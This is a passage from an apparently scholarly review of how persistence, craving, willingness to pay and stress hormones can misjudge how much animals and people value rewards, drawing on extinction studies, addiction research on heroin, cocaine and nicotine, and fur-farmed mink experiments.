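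If each reward is worth 100, the agent keeps pressing as long as it puts the probability that the reward is still available above 0.005, and it stops after 51 failures. Making the reward ten times as valuable less than doubles the agent's persistence. In general, let p be the chance that a press produces a reward while the reward is available, R the value of the reward and c the cost of a press. An agent that starts with even odds that the reward is available stops once the number of failures reaches ln((pR − c)/c) divided by −ln(1 − p). For all but very small rewards, persistence grows roughly with the logarithm of the reward.

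| Chance that a press pays while the supply is on | Value of each reward | Starting probability that the supply is on | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 51 |
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 43 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 49 |

When the chance that a press brings the reward falls from one in ten to one in twenty, each press is worth half as much, yet the agent persists for 43 failures instead of 28. An agent that starts out 90 per cent confident that the reward is available persists for 49 failures, nearly as many as an agent that starts out 50 per cent confident but seeks a reward ten times larger. An observer who misjudged the agent's initial confidence could therefore be wrong about the size of the reward by almost a factor of ten.

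This agent looks only one press ahead, so it ignores the value of information. A success would bring 10 and also show that the supply is on. If the agent could then make another 100 presses at an average profit of 0.95 each, those presses would add 95, making the success worth 105. An agent that took this into account would stop after 51 failures instead of 28, even though it values each reward at only 10.

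### Partial rewards, large rewards and brain stimulation

Animals usually persist longer after rewards stop if their responses were rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, describes it as occurring in many species and under a wide range of conditions. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports a similar pattern in children. While learning a rule, some children got a reward for every correct response and others for only some. The partly rewarded children learned the rule less well but followed it more after the rewards stopped. Their correct responses fell from 66 to 59 per cent, compared with a fall from 75 to 51 per cent among the children who had been rewarded every time.

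One explanation, close to the lever example, is that partial reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training because the animal has met runs of failure before. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes this idea. *Affective–associative two-process theory* explains another, that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. The agent rewarded on one press in ten gave up after 28 presses, when it had missed 2.8 expected rewards, while the agent used to a reward on every press gave up after missing one.

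The effect might also occur without any belief about the supply. *Avian Emotions* points out that when trials follow each other closely, an animal still remembers the last outcome as it starts the next trial. An animal rewarded only some of the time has learned to respond just after a failure, which an animal rewarded every time has never had to do. The man on the corner may have learned in the same way to set out again the morning after a wasted trip, without estimating the chance that his dealer will return.

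Some results don't fit the simple calculation. With rewards worth 10, it predicts that an agent will persist for 14 failures if a quarter of its presses were rewarded before, and for 7 if half were. But in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, responding lasted longest when half the trials had been rewarded, and ended sooner after training with a quarter or all of them rewarded. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* tested mice with cues that signalled food, and found no partial reinforcement effect once the rate of reward was controlled. For example, a 24-second cue that food always follows and a 12-second cue that food follows half the time have the same rate, one reward per 24 seconds of cue. Another laboratory reported an effect in mice with matched rates, but its two groups were already responding at different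 levels before extinction began.

Larger rewards can even make animals give up sooner. In 1958, Stewart Hulse reported an experiment in which rats ran down an alley for a large or a small amount of food. Among rats that had found food on every run, those used to the large amount slowed down more quickly once the food stopped, but among rats that had found food on only some runs, those used to the large amount kept going longer. The agent with the lever never behaves like the first group, because a larger reward can only raise the number of presses it makes. Abram Amsel explained the rats' behavior by proposing that missing an expected reward is frustrating, and more so if the reward is large. In his account, frustration disrupts the running of rats that are new to it, whereas partly rewarded rats have learned to keep running despite it. If he was right, an animal may stop quickly partly because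 the reward was so good.

The contrast is even sharper with electrical stimulation of the brain. Rats will press a lever for it at a very high rate, sometimes for hours, but they often stop soon after the experimenter turns off the current. One reason may be that every press is usually rewarded, so a failure is obvious. Another is that each pulse may briefly create a desire for the next. C. I. Howarth and J. A. Deutsch tested the second explanation in 1962 by taking the lever away for a short time after the last pulse. The rats pressed less when they got it back, even though they had made no unrewarded presses while it was gone. On this explanation, the rats stop because the desire fades within seconds, not because they have learned that the current is off. Measuring only their persistence would therefore suggest that the stimulation mattered little to them, even though their rate of pressing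 suggests that it mattered a lot.

### Behavioural momentum

Behavioural momentum theory, a rival account developed by John Nevin and his colleagues, implies that generous rewards should usually make behaviour more persistent. The theory compares behaviour to a moving object. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* explains that the rate of responding corresponds to the object's velocity and the rate of reward to its mass. Just as a heavier object is harder to stop, a response should be harder to stop in a situation where rewards have been frequent.

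According to the theory, how fast an animal responds depends on how closely reward follows the response, while how well the response holds up under disruption depends on the total reward the animal has received in that situation, whatever produced it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* concludes that free rewards should slow an animal's responding but make it last longer. Nevin and his colleagues reported this pattern in 1990. Pigeons earned food at the same rate by pecking at keys of two colours, but also received free food when the key was one of those colours. They pecked more slowly at that colour, but their pecking there held up better when the experimenters fed them beforehand or stopped the food.

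*Minimizing resurgence* also gives an equation for how responding declines. If no other reward is on offer during extinction, the equation becomes

B(t)/B(0) = 10^(−t(c + dr)/√r)

where B(t)/B(0) is the fraction of the original responding that remains after t sessions, r is the earlier rate of reward, c is the disruption from breaking the link between response and reward, and d measures how much the loss of the rewards themselves changes the situation. To illustrate, let c = 1, d = 0.001 and t = 5. An animal that used to get 20 rewards an hour would keep 7 per cent of its responding, and one that used to get 120 would keep 31 per cent. At very high rates the dr term takes over. The figure is 48 per cent for 1,000 rewards an hour and only 40 per cent for 4,000. The theory can therefore accommodate the partial reinforcement effect by treating the end of constant reward as an unusually large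 change.

The lever example implies that, over the ordinary range, an agent persists for longer when rewards have been rarer. Tests that disrupt responding without stopping the reward can help, because the animal or person has no reason to doubt that rewards are still available. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, people responded for rewards with a computer mouse, which the experimenters then replaced with a stiff, spring-loaded button. Responding was generally more persistent where rewards had been more frequent, but the size of the rewards made no systematic difference.

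This supports momentum theory's claim about reward rate, but it makes persistence a worse measure of how good any one reward is. If the theory applies to the man, his visits may last partly because he often got heroin on that corner and also found company and cigarettes there. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* compares momentum theory with a competing model, in which a behaviour returns when its value rises again relative to the alternatives. If that model is right, his return to the corner after a failed treatment would reveal something about relative value, provided the observer also knew what the treatment had offered and then withdrawn.

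### Testing whether the animal still wants the outcome

Experimenters can use extinction to study value if they hold expectations constant. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. They then made the rats ill after the rats ate one of the two kinds, so the rats came to avoid it. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came. Rats averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free ones.

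Both groups had the same training, so they had the same reason to expect that a press would produce pellets. As in the experiment on smokers' moods, they had no results to learn from during the test, so the difference between the groups must have come from what each rat expected the pellets to be worth. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and they call behaviour that responds to it goal-directed.

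Behaviour that doesn't respond to a change in the reward's value is a habit. In later experiments by Adams, rats with much more training went on pressing at the usual rate for pellets they had come to avoid. On the standard explanation, reward had strengthened a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the pellet's value no longer affected whether the rat pressed. The pressing is some evidence that the rat once liked the pellets, but no evidence that it would gain anything by getting one now.

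Many researchers have suspected that drugs are especially likely to produce habits. Hogarth counts four experiments in which rats learned to respond for a drug and for food in separate sessions. Devaluing the food reduced food seeking, but devaluing the drug did not change drug seeking. In three other experiments, drug seeking was goal-directed at first and became habitual with long training. Hogarth also cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which rats used one lever to gain access to a second lever that delivered cocaine. The rats immediately worked less at the first lever after the experimenters made the second useless.

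Hogarth doubts that such habits explain much human addiction. Rats mostly form them when they have only one lever, and stay goal-directed when a second lever offers a different reward. The habits also break down as soon as pressing delivers the devalued drug. People have many options, and drug users usually get the drug they seek, so he thinks the conditions that preserve a habit are rare outside the laboratory.

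The second reason is weaker for the man on the corner. His dealer is gone, so he never gets a dose from which he might learn that the drug has lost its value. Habit could therefore explain more of a fruitless search than of ordinary drug use. But he still has other things to do with his evening, and experiments on rats with two levers suggest that having alternatives should keep his search goal-directed.

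Experiments with people have mostly failed to find the habits that the theory predicts. Hogarth found 11 devaluation tests with drug users, in which experimenters let people eat or smoke until they wanted no more, told them that an outcome no longer earned money, or disconnected one of two wires that delivered shocks. If users were prone to habit, they should have been slower than other people to drop the now-pointless response, or more dependent users should have been slower than less dependent ones. Eight tests found neither. In the other three, the users who did badly also knew less about which cues, responses and outcomes went together, and Hogarth suggests they had not engaged with the task. Another kind of test checks whether people use their knowledge of how choices lead to rewards or just repeat whatever was rewarded last time. The results of four of nine such tests supported habit.

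Creating habits in people by training them for longer, as Adams did with rats, has also proved difficult. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. These failures are good evidence that a few days of laboratory practice don't reliably stop people from considering what an outcome is worth, but weaker evidence about someone who has walked to the same corner every evening for ten years.

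### Seeking that grows during abstinence

If the man stays away from the corner for two months, its pull on him may grow at first, as the pull of drug cues often does in rats. In 2001, Jeffrey Grimm and his colleagues reported that rats pressed a lever more for cues they associated with cocaine after weeks without the drug than after a day. Researchers call this the incubation of craving. The earlier studies of opioid cues also found that seeking rose, in their case for about two weeks.

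Rats press more for cocaine with each week of abstinence, but this probably doesn't mean that the drug would benefit them more each week. Withdrawal doesn't easily explain the increase, since in people who have stopped smoking, the craving that cues provoke can grow while background craving and withdrawal subside. Incentive sensitisation explains it better, although slower changes in mood could also contribute.

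*Discriminative stimuli are sufficient for incubation of cocaine craving* reports that rats' cocaine seeking depended heavily on whether they expected the drug. The rats learned that pressing a lever would bring cocaine during one signal but not during another. During abstinence, seeking increased under the first signal but stayed low under the second, and the rats still distinguished between the two after 300 days. Their need for cocaine can hardly have risen and fallen each time the signal changed, so their low rate of pressing under the second signal does not show that they had stopped valuing the drug.

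Rats' seeking of sucrose can also grow during abstinence, so this growth is not unique to drugs, but it doesn't happen with every reward. In the experiment with the two signals, other rats learned to press for tasty food. They responded more than the cocaine rats in training and on the first day of abstinence, so an observer on that day would have judged that food mattered more than cocaine. But their seeking didn't grow in the same way, so the size of the gap depended on when the test took place. *Comparison of the Time-Dependent Changes in Immediate Early Gene Labeling* found no growth in responding to cues for chocolate pellets, and suggests that keeping the rats hungry throughout may have changed how they valued and sought food.

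### How the measures compare

Researchers can check persistence against other ways of measuring value. Each of the four most common measures also responds to something besides value.

| Measure | What the animal does | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Responding in extinction | Responds when no reward comes | Expectation, past reward schedule, habit |
| Breakpoint | Makes more and more responses for each reward | Tiredness, effects of doses already taken |
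| Resistance to punishment | Accepts shocks to get the reward | Sensitivity to pain, knowledge of what causes the shock |
| Choice | Takes one reward instead of another | Price, delay and quality of the alternative |

Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021), in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, used three of these measures, or similar ones, on the same rats. The rats poked their noses into a hole for cocaine over 45 sessions. Each session included two 15-minute periods in which a light showed that no cocaine was available, and the researchers counted pokes in these periods as persistence. To find the breakpoint, they raised the number of pokes required for a dose from 10 to 20, 30, 45 and so on, until a rat went an hour without earning one. To test resistance to punishment, they gave a shock with the fourth poke and another with the fifth, which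 also delivered the cocaine.

Breakpoint has an advantage over responding in extinction because the reward keeps arriving, so the animal has less reason to doubt that more will come. It also rises with the reward's value, as a measure of value should. In *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, rats met higher response requirements for three food pellets at a time than for one.

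What an animal chooses often matches what it will work hardest for. In *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, all the rats at first worked harder for food pellets than for cocaine. Those that later came to choose cocaine over food also came to work harder for cocaine, while the rest still worked harder for pellets. In *Essential values of cocaine and non‐drug alternatives predict the choice between them*, Kearns, Kim and colleagues (2017) measured how well rats' consumption held up as each reward took more work to get. By this measure, rats valued food more than cocaine, and the sweetener saccharin about as much as cocaine. The more a rat valued cocaine, and the less it valued the alternative, the more often it chose cocaine.

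These rankings depend on what is on offer. Most rats prefer sucrose to commonly misused drugs, but *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* notes that a larger drug dose, or more work required for sucrose, can reverse the preference. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* adds that choice also depends on the animal's income and the availability of substitutes. A choice test therefore compares one amount of a reward, at one work requirement, with one alternative. This tells us less than we might want, but it is clearer than a long run of presses in extinction, where the alternative is whatever else the animal might have been doing in the box.

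Resistance to punishment may not be the best evidence of how strongly a drug controls behavior, because animals can resist as much or more for food. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, male rats gave up less of their reward under punishment when working for food than for cocaine, while females resisted about equally for both. Resistance can also depend on what people believe about the punishment. When Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and his colleagues punished one of two responses in a game, some people kept making it because they had not worked out which response caused the punishment. Some of them stopped after the researchers told them.

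One reason to treat persistence as a measure of value is that it often correlates with the other measures. In Takahashi, Vengeliene and colleagues (2019), *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, 36 rats completed training in a procedure much like Pohořalá's, and a rat passed a test if it scored in the top 40 per cent. If the three scores had been unrelated, we would expect about two rats to pass all three tests and about eight to pass none. Seven passed all three and 11 passed none, so the measures seem to share a common cause, which could well be the value of cocaine to the rat. The remaining 18 rats passed one or two, so the measures are far from interchangeable. A change in the brain can also move two measures together. Wood, Gurha and colleagues (2025), in *Corticotrophin-releasing hormone binding protein in the basolateral amygdala*,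 found that reducing one protein in part of rats' brains raised both their breakpoint for the opioid oxycodone and their seeking after a day without it.

Hogarth uses agreement between measures of drug value to argue against the theory that addiction is a compulsion, meaning a habit so rigid that even direct experience of harm no longer weakens it. If rats accept shocks because the drug is worth it to them, those that resist punishment more should also value the drug more on other measures, whereas compulsion would not require this link. Of the 15 animal studies he tallied, 11 found the link, which supports the drug-value explanation, and four did not, which supports compulsion.

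The majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the 11 studies picked out vulnerable rats with the three-test procedure that Pohořalá and Takahashi used. Rats in its top group have high breakpoints and resist punishment by definition, so comparing them with the bottom group is bound to show the two measures going together. Some of the studies also reported correlations between the measures, which Hogarth says agreed with the group comparisons. But in one of the five, resistance to punishment was unrelated to whether rats chose the drug over social contact. And in Pohořalá's experiment, rats strongly drawn to a lever signalling food later resisted punishment more when responding for cocaine than did rats that went straight to where the food arrived, though the two groups' other scores didn't clearly differ. Something besides the value of cocaine seems to have affected how they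 responded to shocks.

Even if all 11 studies are sound, the drug's value to the rats could come from relief as easily as from pleasure. Hogarth himself suggests that shocks might make some rats take more cocaine because it relieves the distress the shocks cause.

David Epstein, who reviewed Hogarth's paper before publication, objects to setting the theories against each other. His comment on the paper, *Let's agree to agree* (Epstein, 2020), pleads for "not-so-competing theories of addiction". In a podcast episode, *Dr. David Epstein* (2026), he discusses the problems that arise when each theory uses its own definition of addiction, and the case for considering several pathways into it. Researchers also continue to disagree about compulsion. After Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues criticised it as an explanation of addiction, Ersche (2024) replied in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour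 in addiction* that they accept the existence of drug habits but exaggerate the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2025) restates their criticism.

### Cocaine, sweet drinks and water

Cues for drugs and cues for ordinary rewards can differ in how long they keep an animal seeking. Martin-Fardon and Weiss (2017), in *Perseveration of craving*, trained rats to associate particular surroundings with cocaine, alcohol, sweet drinks, or water while dehydrated. They then extinguished the rats' responding and presented the cues again several times, still without reward. At first the cues strongly revived seeking for every reward. Over repeated tests, seeking for the sweet drinks fell back to its extinction level, but seeking for cocaine and alcohol did not.

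The rats that were short of water persisted just as much as the cocaine rats did, so drugs are not the only rewards that can keep an animal trying for so long. Martin-Fardon and Weiss suggest that persistent drug seeking may use some of the same mechanisms that evolved to make animals relieve thirst and other deprivation.

Expectation alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because all the rats had repeated chances to learn that nothing was coming. Deprivation seems to matter more. For a rat that lacks nothing, a sweet drink is a treat, and going without it is close to neutral. For a dehydrated rat, lacking water is very bad, and drinking mostly returns it to normal. The rats persisted longer for the reward whose absence was worse. We can't conclude from this that the cocaine rats were also escaping something bad, since different causes can produce equal persistence. But an observer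 who knew only how long the thirsty rats kept trying could correctly infer that the reward mattered to them, and still be mistaken in thinking they wanted it because it was delicious.

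## How much people and animals want what they believe they cannot have

A rat in extinction has to discover that a reward has stopped coming. People can know in advance that something is unavailable, and often when they will be able to get it again, so researchers can ask them how much they want it in the meantime. This matters for the man looking for heroin because the value of lacking the drug (L) may vary. Lacking it may be much worse on an evening when he thinks he could find some than when he knows there is none in town.

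### Smokers who know when they can next smoke

In 2010, Reuven Dar and his colleagues reported a study of flight attendants who smoked. The attendants rated their craving on a round trip, with legs of 3 to 5.5 hours each, and on a one-way flight of 8 to 13 hours. On both, craving rose gradually and peaked as landing approached. Craving was about as strong at the end of the first short leg as at the end of the long flight, although the attendants on the long flight had gone without nicotine for much longer. After the same number of hours without a cigarette, attendants who were about to land craved one much more than those who still had hours to fly.

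An observer who measured a smoker's craving only near landing would overestimate how much it worsened the whole flight. Suppose craving makes each hour of a ten-hour flight worse by 2, except the last, which it makes worse by 6. The total is 24, but applying the last hour's figure to the whole flight gives 60. We mostly see people seek a thing when they think they can get it, so estimates of L that rely on seeking may come from the worst hours.

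Flight attendants are busy for much of a flight, and work may take their minds off smoking. Religious rules allow a different comparison, because Orthodox Jews do not smoke on the Sabbath, which lasts about 25 hours. In 2005, Dar and other colleagues compared 20 heavy smokers on a Sabbath, on a workday when they smoked as usual, and on a workday when they abstained for the study. The smokers craved cigarettes less on the Sabbath than on either workday, and they were somewhat less irritable. Their cravings were about equally strong on the two workdays.

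The smokers went without nicotine on both the Sabbath and the second workday, so a lack of nicotine can't explain the difference between those days. But on the Sabbath the men were not at work and probably saw hardly anyone smoke. They also rated their craving afterwards, and someone who thinks it wrong to smoke on the Sabbath may be reluctant to report that he wanted to.

*Nicotine Addiction and Withdrawal among Orthodox Jews* (2017) found no sign that Orthodox smokers were less addicted than other smokers. Orthodox and non-Orthodox men were both strongly addicted, and they had similar craving and withdrawal symptoms after a weekday night without cigarettes. Yet the Orthodox men reported little craving and few withdrawal symptoms during the Sabbath. If only their craving had fallen, they might have felt just as bad without thinking about cigarettes. Since their withdrawal symptoms fell too,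 going without cigarettes seems to have been less unpleasant for them that day.

If heroin works in the same way, the man's hope of finding some may be part of what makes his evening bad. Suppose having heroin is worth 0 to him, lacking it is worth −6 while he thinks he might find some, and lacking it is worth −2 once he is sure he won't. An observer who infers from his search that he is suffering is right, and a dose would make him better off by 6. But he would be better off by 4 without a dose if he became convinced that nobody in town had any. That gain may be too optimistic for someone in severe opioid withdrawal, since believing there is no heroin in town is unlikely to stop him vomiting.

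### Expecting a puff in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can change whether smokers expect to smoke while keeping the rest of the day the same. In *The urge to smoke depends on the expectation of smoking*, Dols, van den Hout and colleagues (2002) put 32 daily smokers in two settings, one that signalled they would get a puff of a cigarette and one that signalled they would not. In each setting, the smokers sometimes saw cigarettes and a lighter. They had a stronger urge to smoke where they expected a puff. Seeing the cigarettes strengthened the urge further in that setting but had no significant effect in the other.

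Dols and colleagues concluded that cigarettes and lighters produce craving mainly by leading smokers to expect to smoke. Their finding is some evidence against the view that such cues become attractive in themselves, because the cigarettes should then have produced some craving in both settings. However, with 32 participants the study could have missed a small effect, and one puff is a small reward to expect.

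Experiments with other drugs have produced less consistent results. In one, people dependent on cocaine all received a dose, but those who were sure they would get it reported more craving beforehand than those who thought they had a one-in-three chance. Two experiments with alcohol found that availability did not affect the craving that drinks provoked. In another, people craved alcohol more when they thought they couldn't have any. Stephen Tiffany's theory of craving predicts this last result. He proposed that experienced users take a drug automatically, without much craving, and start to crave it when something interrupts the routine.

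Timing may explain why some studies found no effect of expectation. Matt Field and Theodora Duka found that smokers craved no more when they expected to smoke, but even those who expected a cigarette had to wait about 20 minutes for it. Heavy users may also respond less to what they are told about availability. Field and other colleagues told social drinkers before each trial that their chance of getting beer was 100, 50 or 0 per cent, then tracked their eyes as they looked at pictures. Lighter drinkers paid more attention to pictures of alcohol when they expected beer, whereas heavier drinkers did so whatever their chance of getting it. However, in a later experiment, expectation affected light and heavy drinkers alike.

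There is fairly good evidence that smokers crave less when they know they cannot smoke for a while, but the evidence for a similar effect with other drugs, especially alcohol, is weaker. If heavy heroin users respond like the heavier drinkers in the first eye-tracking experiment, the man may crave heroin just as much after learning that his dealer has gone.

### Heroin that has no effect

Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, so a person who takes it can still buy and inject heroin, but the reward, the drug's effect, is unavailable. If people crave a drug because they expect its effect, those taking naltrexone should crave heroin less.

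*Does naltrexone affect craving in abstinent opioid-dependent patients?* (Dijkstra, De Jong and colleagues, 2007) followed 272 patients who had used heroin for an average of 12 years. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average craving was 23 before treatment, when all were using opioids. It was 6 when they left the clinic after a week of rapid detoxification, by which time all were taking naltrexone. The researchers tested the patients' urine after 1, 5 and 10 months. Those who had relapsed craved more than those who were abstinent, but among the abstinent patients, those who took naltrexone craved no less than those who didn't.

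This is weak evidence against the role of expectation. Abstinent patients craved heroin so little that naltrexone had hardly any craving to reduce, and the researchers measured craving in surroundings with nothing to provoke it. Patients also decided whether to keep taking the tablets, and those who stopped may have been the ones who felt confident without them. Some of them may have come to regard heroin as out of the question, much as the Orthodox smokers regarded cigarettes on a Saturday. Patients who kept taking naltrexone could make heroin work again by stopping the daily tablets for a few days.

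One of the questionnaires had a separate part about wanting heroin to relieve bad feelings. After a month, the patients who had relapsed reported more craving overall than the others, but did not score significantly higher on this part. At the later tests they did. We would expect this if relief becomes more important as use continues, but patients also joined and left the relapsed group between tests, which may explain the change instead.

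Trials comparing naltrexone with a placebo have given mixed results. Dijkstra and colleagues mention two in which patients on naltrexone craved less, one that found no difference, and one that found a difference only in the first month. These trials are hard to interpret because a patient on placebo who tries heroin gets its full effect, and using heroin may increase craving. The placebo group could therefore crave more even if naltrexone did nothing to reduce craving directly.

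In an experiment reported in 1976, Steven Mirin and his colleagues tracked patients' craving for heroin as its availability changed. Craving rose while they used heroin without a blocker and fell during detoxification and treatment with naltrexone. When heroin became available again, craving returned in only some patients. Its return fits the smoking studies, but availability alone doesn't seem to make everyone want heroin.

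Long-acting naltrexone injections are a better way to make heroin's effect unavailable, because a patient can't undo one the next morning. Studies of them report less craving and a weaker response to drug cues in parts of the brain. But the injections also reduce people's response to sweet tastes, so they may make many things less appealing, whatever the patient believes about heroin.

### What people will pay while craving

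Craving ratings are hard to compare between people, since one person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 30. Researchers can instead ask how much people would pay. In 2010, James MacKillop and his colleagues exposed heavy drinkers to water and then to alcohol, and asked each time how many drinks they would buy at various prices. After exposure to alcohol, the drinkers craved it more, wanted more drinks when they were free, and kept buying at higher prices. But craving and demand were only modestly correlated, so the drinkers with the strongest cravings were often not the ones willing to pay the most.

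In *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) gave $5 each to 44 people who had not eaten for four hours. The participants placed real bids for 15 snacks and drinks in an auction where people do best by bidding the most they would pay. Each then spent three minutes with a Snickers bar, some Cheetos or a Coke while remembering a time they had consumed it. Their bids for that item rose by $0.66, or 38 per cent, and its typical rank among the 15 rose from eighth to fourth.

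The effect was more specific than hunger. Bids for the most similar of the other items rose by $0.26, while bids for the least similar hardly changed. The effect faded at a rate that would have ended it after about two hours. A ranking of the snacks based on one set of bids would therefore differ from a ranking based on the same people's bids a few minutes later.

In a second experiment, Konova and colleagues tested whether craving adds a fixed amount to what people will pay for a snack or multiplies it. They had 45 other people bid for between one and eight units. Suppose someone would normally pay $1 for one bar, $2 for two and $3 for three. If craving is a discomfort that one bar would end, and ending it is worth 50 cents, the bids should become $1.50, $2.50 and $3.50. If craving makes every bar worth half as much again, they should become $1.50, $3.00 and $4.50. The participants' bids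 fitted multiplication better.

This is evidence against the simplest relief account of snack cravings, in which one bar would be enough to end the discomfort. It is equally consistent with each further bar relieving more of the discomfort and with people wanting the bars for pleasure.

Craving can also affect what people will pay for something they won't receive for days. In 2007, Gary Badger and his colleagues reported an experiment with patients taking buprenorphine, an opioid medicine, for heroin dependence. The patients valued an extra dose more highly just before their usual dose, when they were craving it, than just after. This was true even when they had to wait five days for the extra dose.

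The value of that later dose to a patient depends on how he will feel in five days, and his craving this morning is poor evidence of that. If he puts two different prices on the same dose for the same future day, at least one of them does not match what he will gain from it. The lower price may be the wrong one, even though he was calm when he gave it, because someone who has just had a dose may underestimate how bad it is to need one.

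### Failing to win a prize

The people in these experiments expected to be able to get what they craved, even if they had to give something up for it. Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv (2010) studied people who tried to win a prize and failed. These participants became willing to pay more for the prize, but they were also more likely to trade it away once they had it. Litt, Khan and Shiv concluded that failing to get the prize made people want it more and like it less.

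An observer who used their offers to rank how much they would enjoy the prize would have got the order backwards. The evidence that those who offered more liked it less is indirect, though, because someone might trade away a prize that reminds him of losing while still thinking it a good object.

The result appears to conflict with the studies of the Sabbath, in which people who couldn't have something wanted it less. One difference is that the participants had hoped to win the prize and could still buy it afterwards, whereas the smokers had never expected to smoke on a Saturday. Abram Amsel's idea that missing an expected reward is frustrating would explain why expectation matters. If so, the man might want heroin more on a Friday when his dealer cancels at the last minute than on one when he never expected a delivery.

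### Mink without a pool

Researchers cannot tell a mink that its swimming pool will be unavailable for a few days, so they have to judge from its behaviour and its body how much it minds. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, measured both how hard mink would work for a resource and how they reacted to losing it.

Sixteen farm-raised mink each lived in an ordinary cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment contained a shallow pool, one was empty, and others contained a second nest, toys, or objects such as traffic cones that the researchers changed every day. The researchers added weights of up to 1.25 kilograms to the doors and recorded how often the mink still pushed through. The mink valued the pool most by all four measures, including the heaviest door they would open.

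The researchers then denied 14 of the mink one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in their urine. In the manuscript version of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, cortisol rose by 34 per cent when the mink had no access to the pool and by 50 per cent when they had no food. (Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy* gave the pool figure as 50 per cent.) The manuscript treats the two rises as equivalent, but with 14 animals its printed test result would normally indicate a significant difference. Either the test result is a misprint or the mink found a day without food more stressful than a day without the pool.

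Cortisol did not rise when the researchers closed the second nest or the empty compartment, so a closed door was not enough to upset the mink. But cortisol can rise for reasons other than distress, such as exertion, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to be those whose activity increased most. In *To swim or not to swim*, a review of research on mink and water, Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) add that mink like to drink from the pool, so closing it may leave them short of water.

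Later experiments gave mixed results. Vinke and colleagues describe one in which mink scrabbled to get back to the pool but showed no significant rise in stress hormones. In another, the hormones rose to a peak in the second week without the pool, then fell. Individual mink also differ a lot. In one group of 40, 14 never entered the water.

A clear rise in cortisol would show that mink used to a pool are worse off for a while after losing it, which concerns H and L. It wouldn't answer a farmer's main question, whether mink that have never had a pool would be better off with one, because that depends on H and N. According to Vinke and colleagues, mink with no experience of swimming water don't consistently do more of the repetitive pacing that often indicates poor welfare in caged animals. They suggest that swimming water creates the motivation to swim, an idea they take from research on drug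 addiction.

If they are right, we might have H = 5, N = 0 and L = −3, at least for the first two weeks. Pools would still be good for the mink, but a farm that had never had pools would not be making its mink suffer in the way the cortisol results suggest. If mink instead miss swimming without ever having done it, N could be as low as L. The absence of extra pacing is some evidence against this, but a mink could have a dull life without pacing more than its neighbours.

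### Whether mink want what they cannot see

Mink might push hard on a door partly because they can see or smell what is behind it. Farm mink have no pool in view, so the experiments could be a poor guide to what they want. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink with food, a bath, toys and unpredictable social contact. In one arrangement the mink could see or smell the resources when they chose a door, and in the other the resources were farther away behind screens.

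Hiding the resources did not change the heaviest door the mink would open to reach them, but for some resources it did change other measures, such as how often the mink visited. The mink's motivation to reach toys fell, and their motivation to reach company may have fallen too. Vinke and colleagues tentatively infer that seeing the water makes little difference to how much mink want a bath. With only six mink, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

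Hiding a pool is also different from making it unavailable. A mink pushing at a screened door had good reason to expect the bath to be there, like a smoker whose cigarettes are in a drawer. The best comparison with the Sabbath would be a mink that had learned to recognise days when the pool was closed. The experiment with two signals showed that rats can learn this kind of rule about cocaine, so mink might learn it about water.

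Without such training, mink probably don't stop expecting access within a day. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, report that mink kept trying to reach food and swimming water when shut out from them, but didn't keep trying to reach other resources. A mink that is still trying to get in may expect the door to open. The extra cortisol might then be more like the craving of a flight attendant who smokes and is about to land than the calm of an Orthodox Jewish smoker on the Sabbath. The fall in stress hormones after the second week might mean that the mink had stopped expecting the pool, or that they had got used to living without it.

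### When heroin ran short in Australia

At the start of 2001, heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia. Prices rose and purity fell. Louisa Degenhardt, Carolyn Day, Don Weatherburn and other researchers found that many users took less heroin, and some turned to other drugs, particularly cocaine in Sydney. Fatal heroin overdoses fell sharply.

The move to cocaine is hard to explain if users were seeking heroin only to end opioid withdrawal, because cocaine doesn't do that. They may have wanted to get high, or to escape boredom or low spirits, and found that cocaine served the same purpose. Or dealers who had run out of heroin may have offered them cocaine, in which case the switch is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

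We also can't conclude that going without heroin was easy for the people who used less. A user will stop buying once a dose is no longer worth what it takes to get, even if his evenings without heroin are as bad as ever. Or he might stop because he no longer expects to find any, and then his evenings might improve. Records of how much heroin people used don't distinguish the two cases. Surveys of current users are also likely to miss anyone who gave up drugs altogether, and those people may have found the shortage easiest to bear.

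Most users could still get some heroin if they paid enough and searched long enough. The shortage is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a higher price and a longer search than of what happens when they believe the drug is gone.

### Where craving, payment and stress disagree

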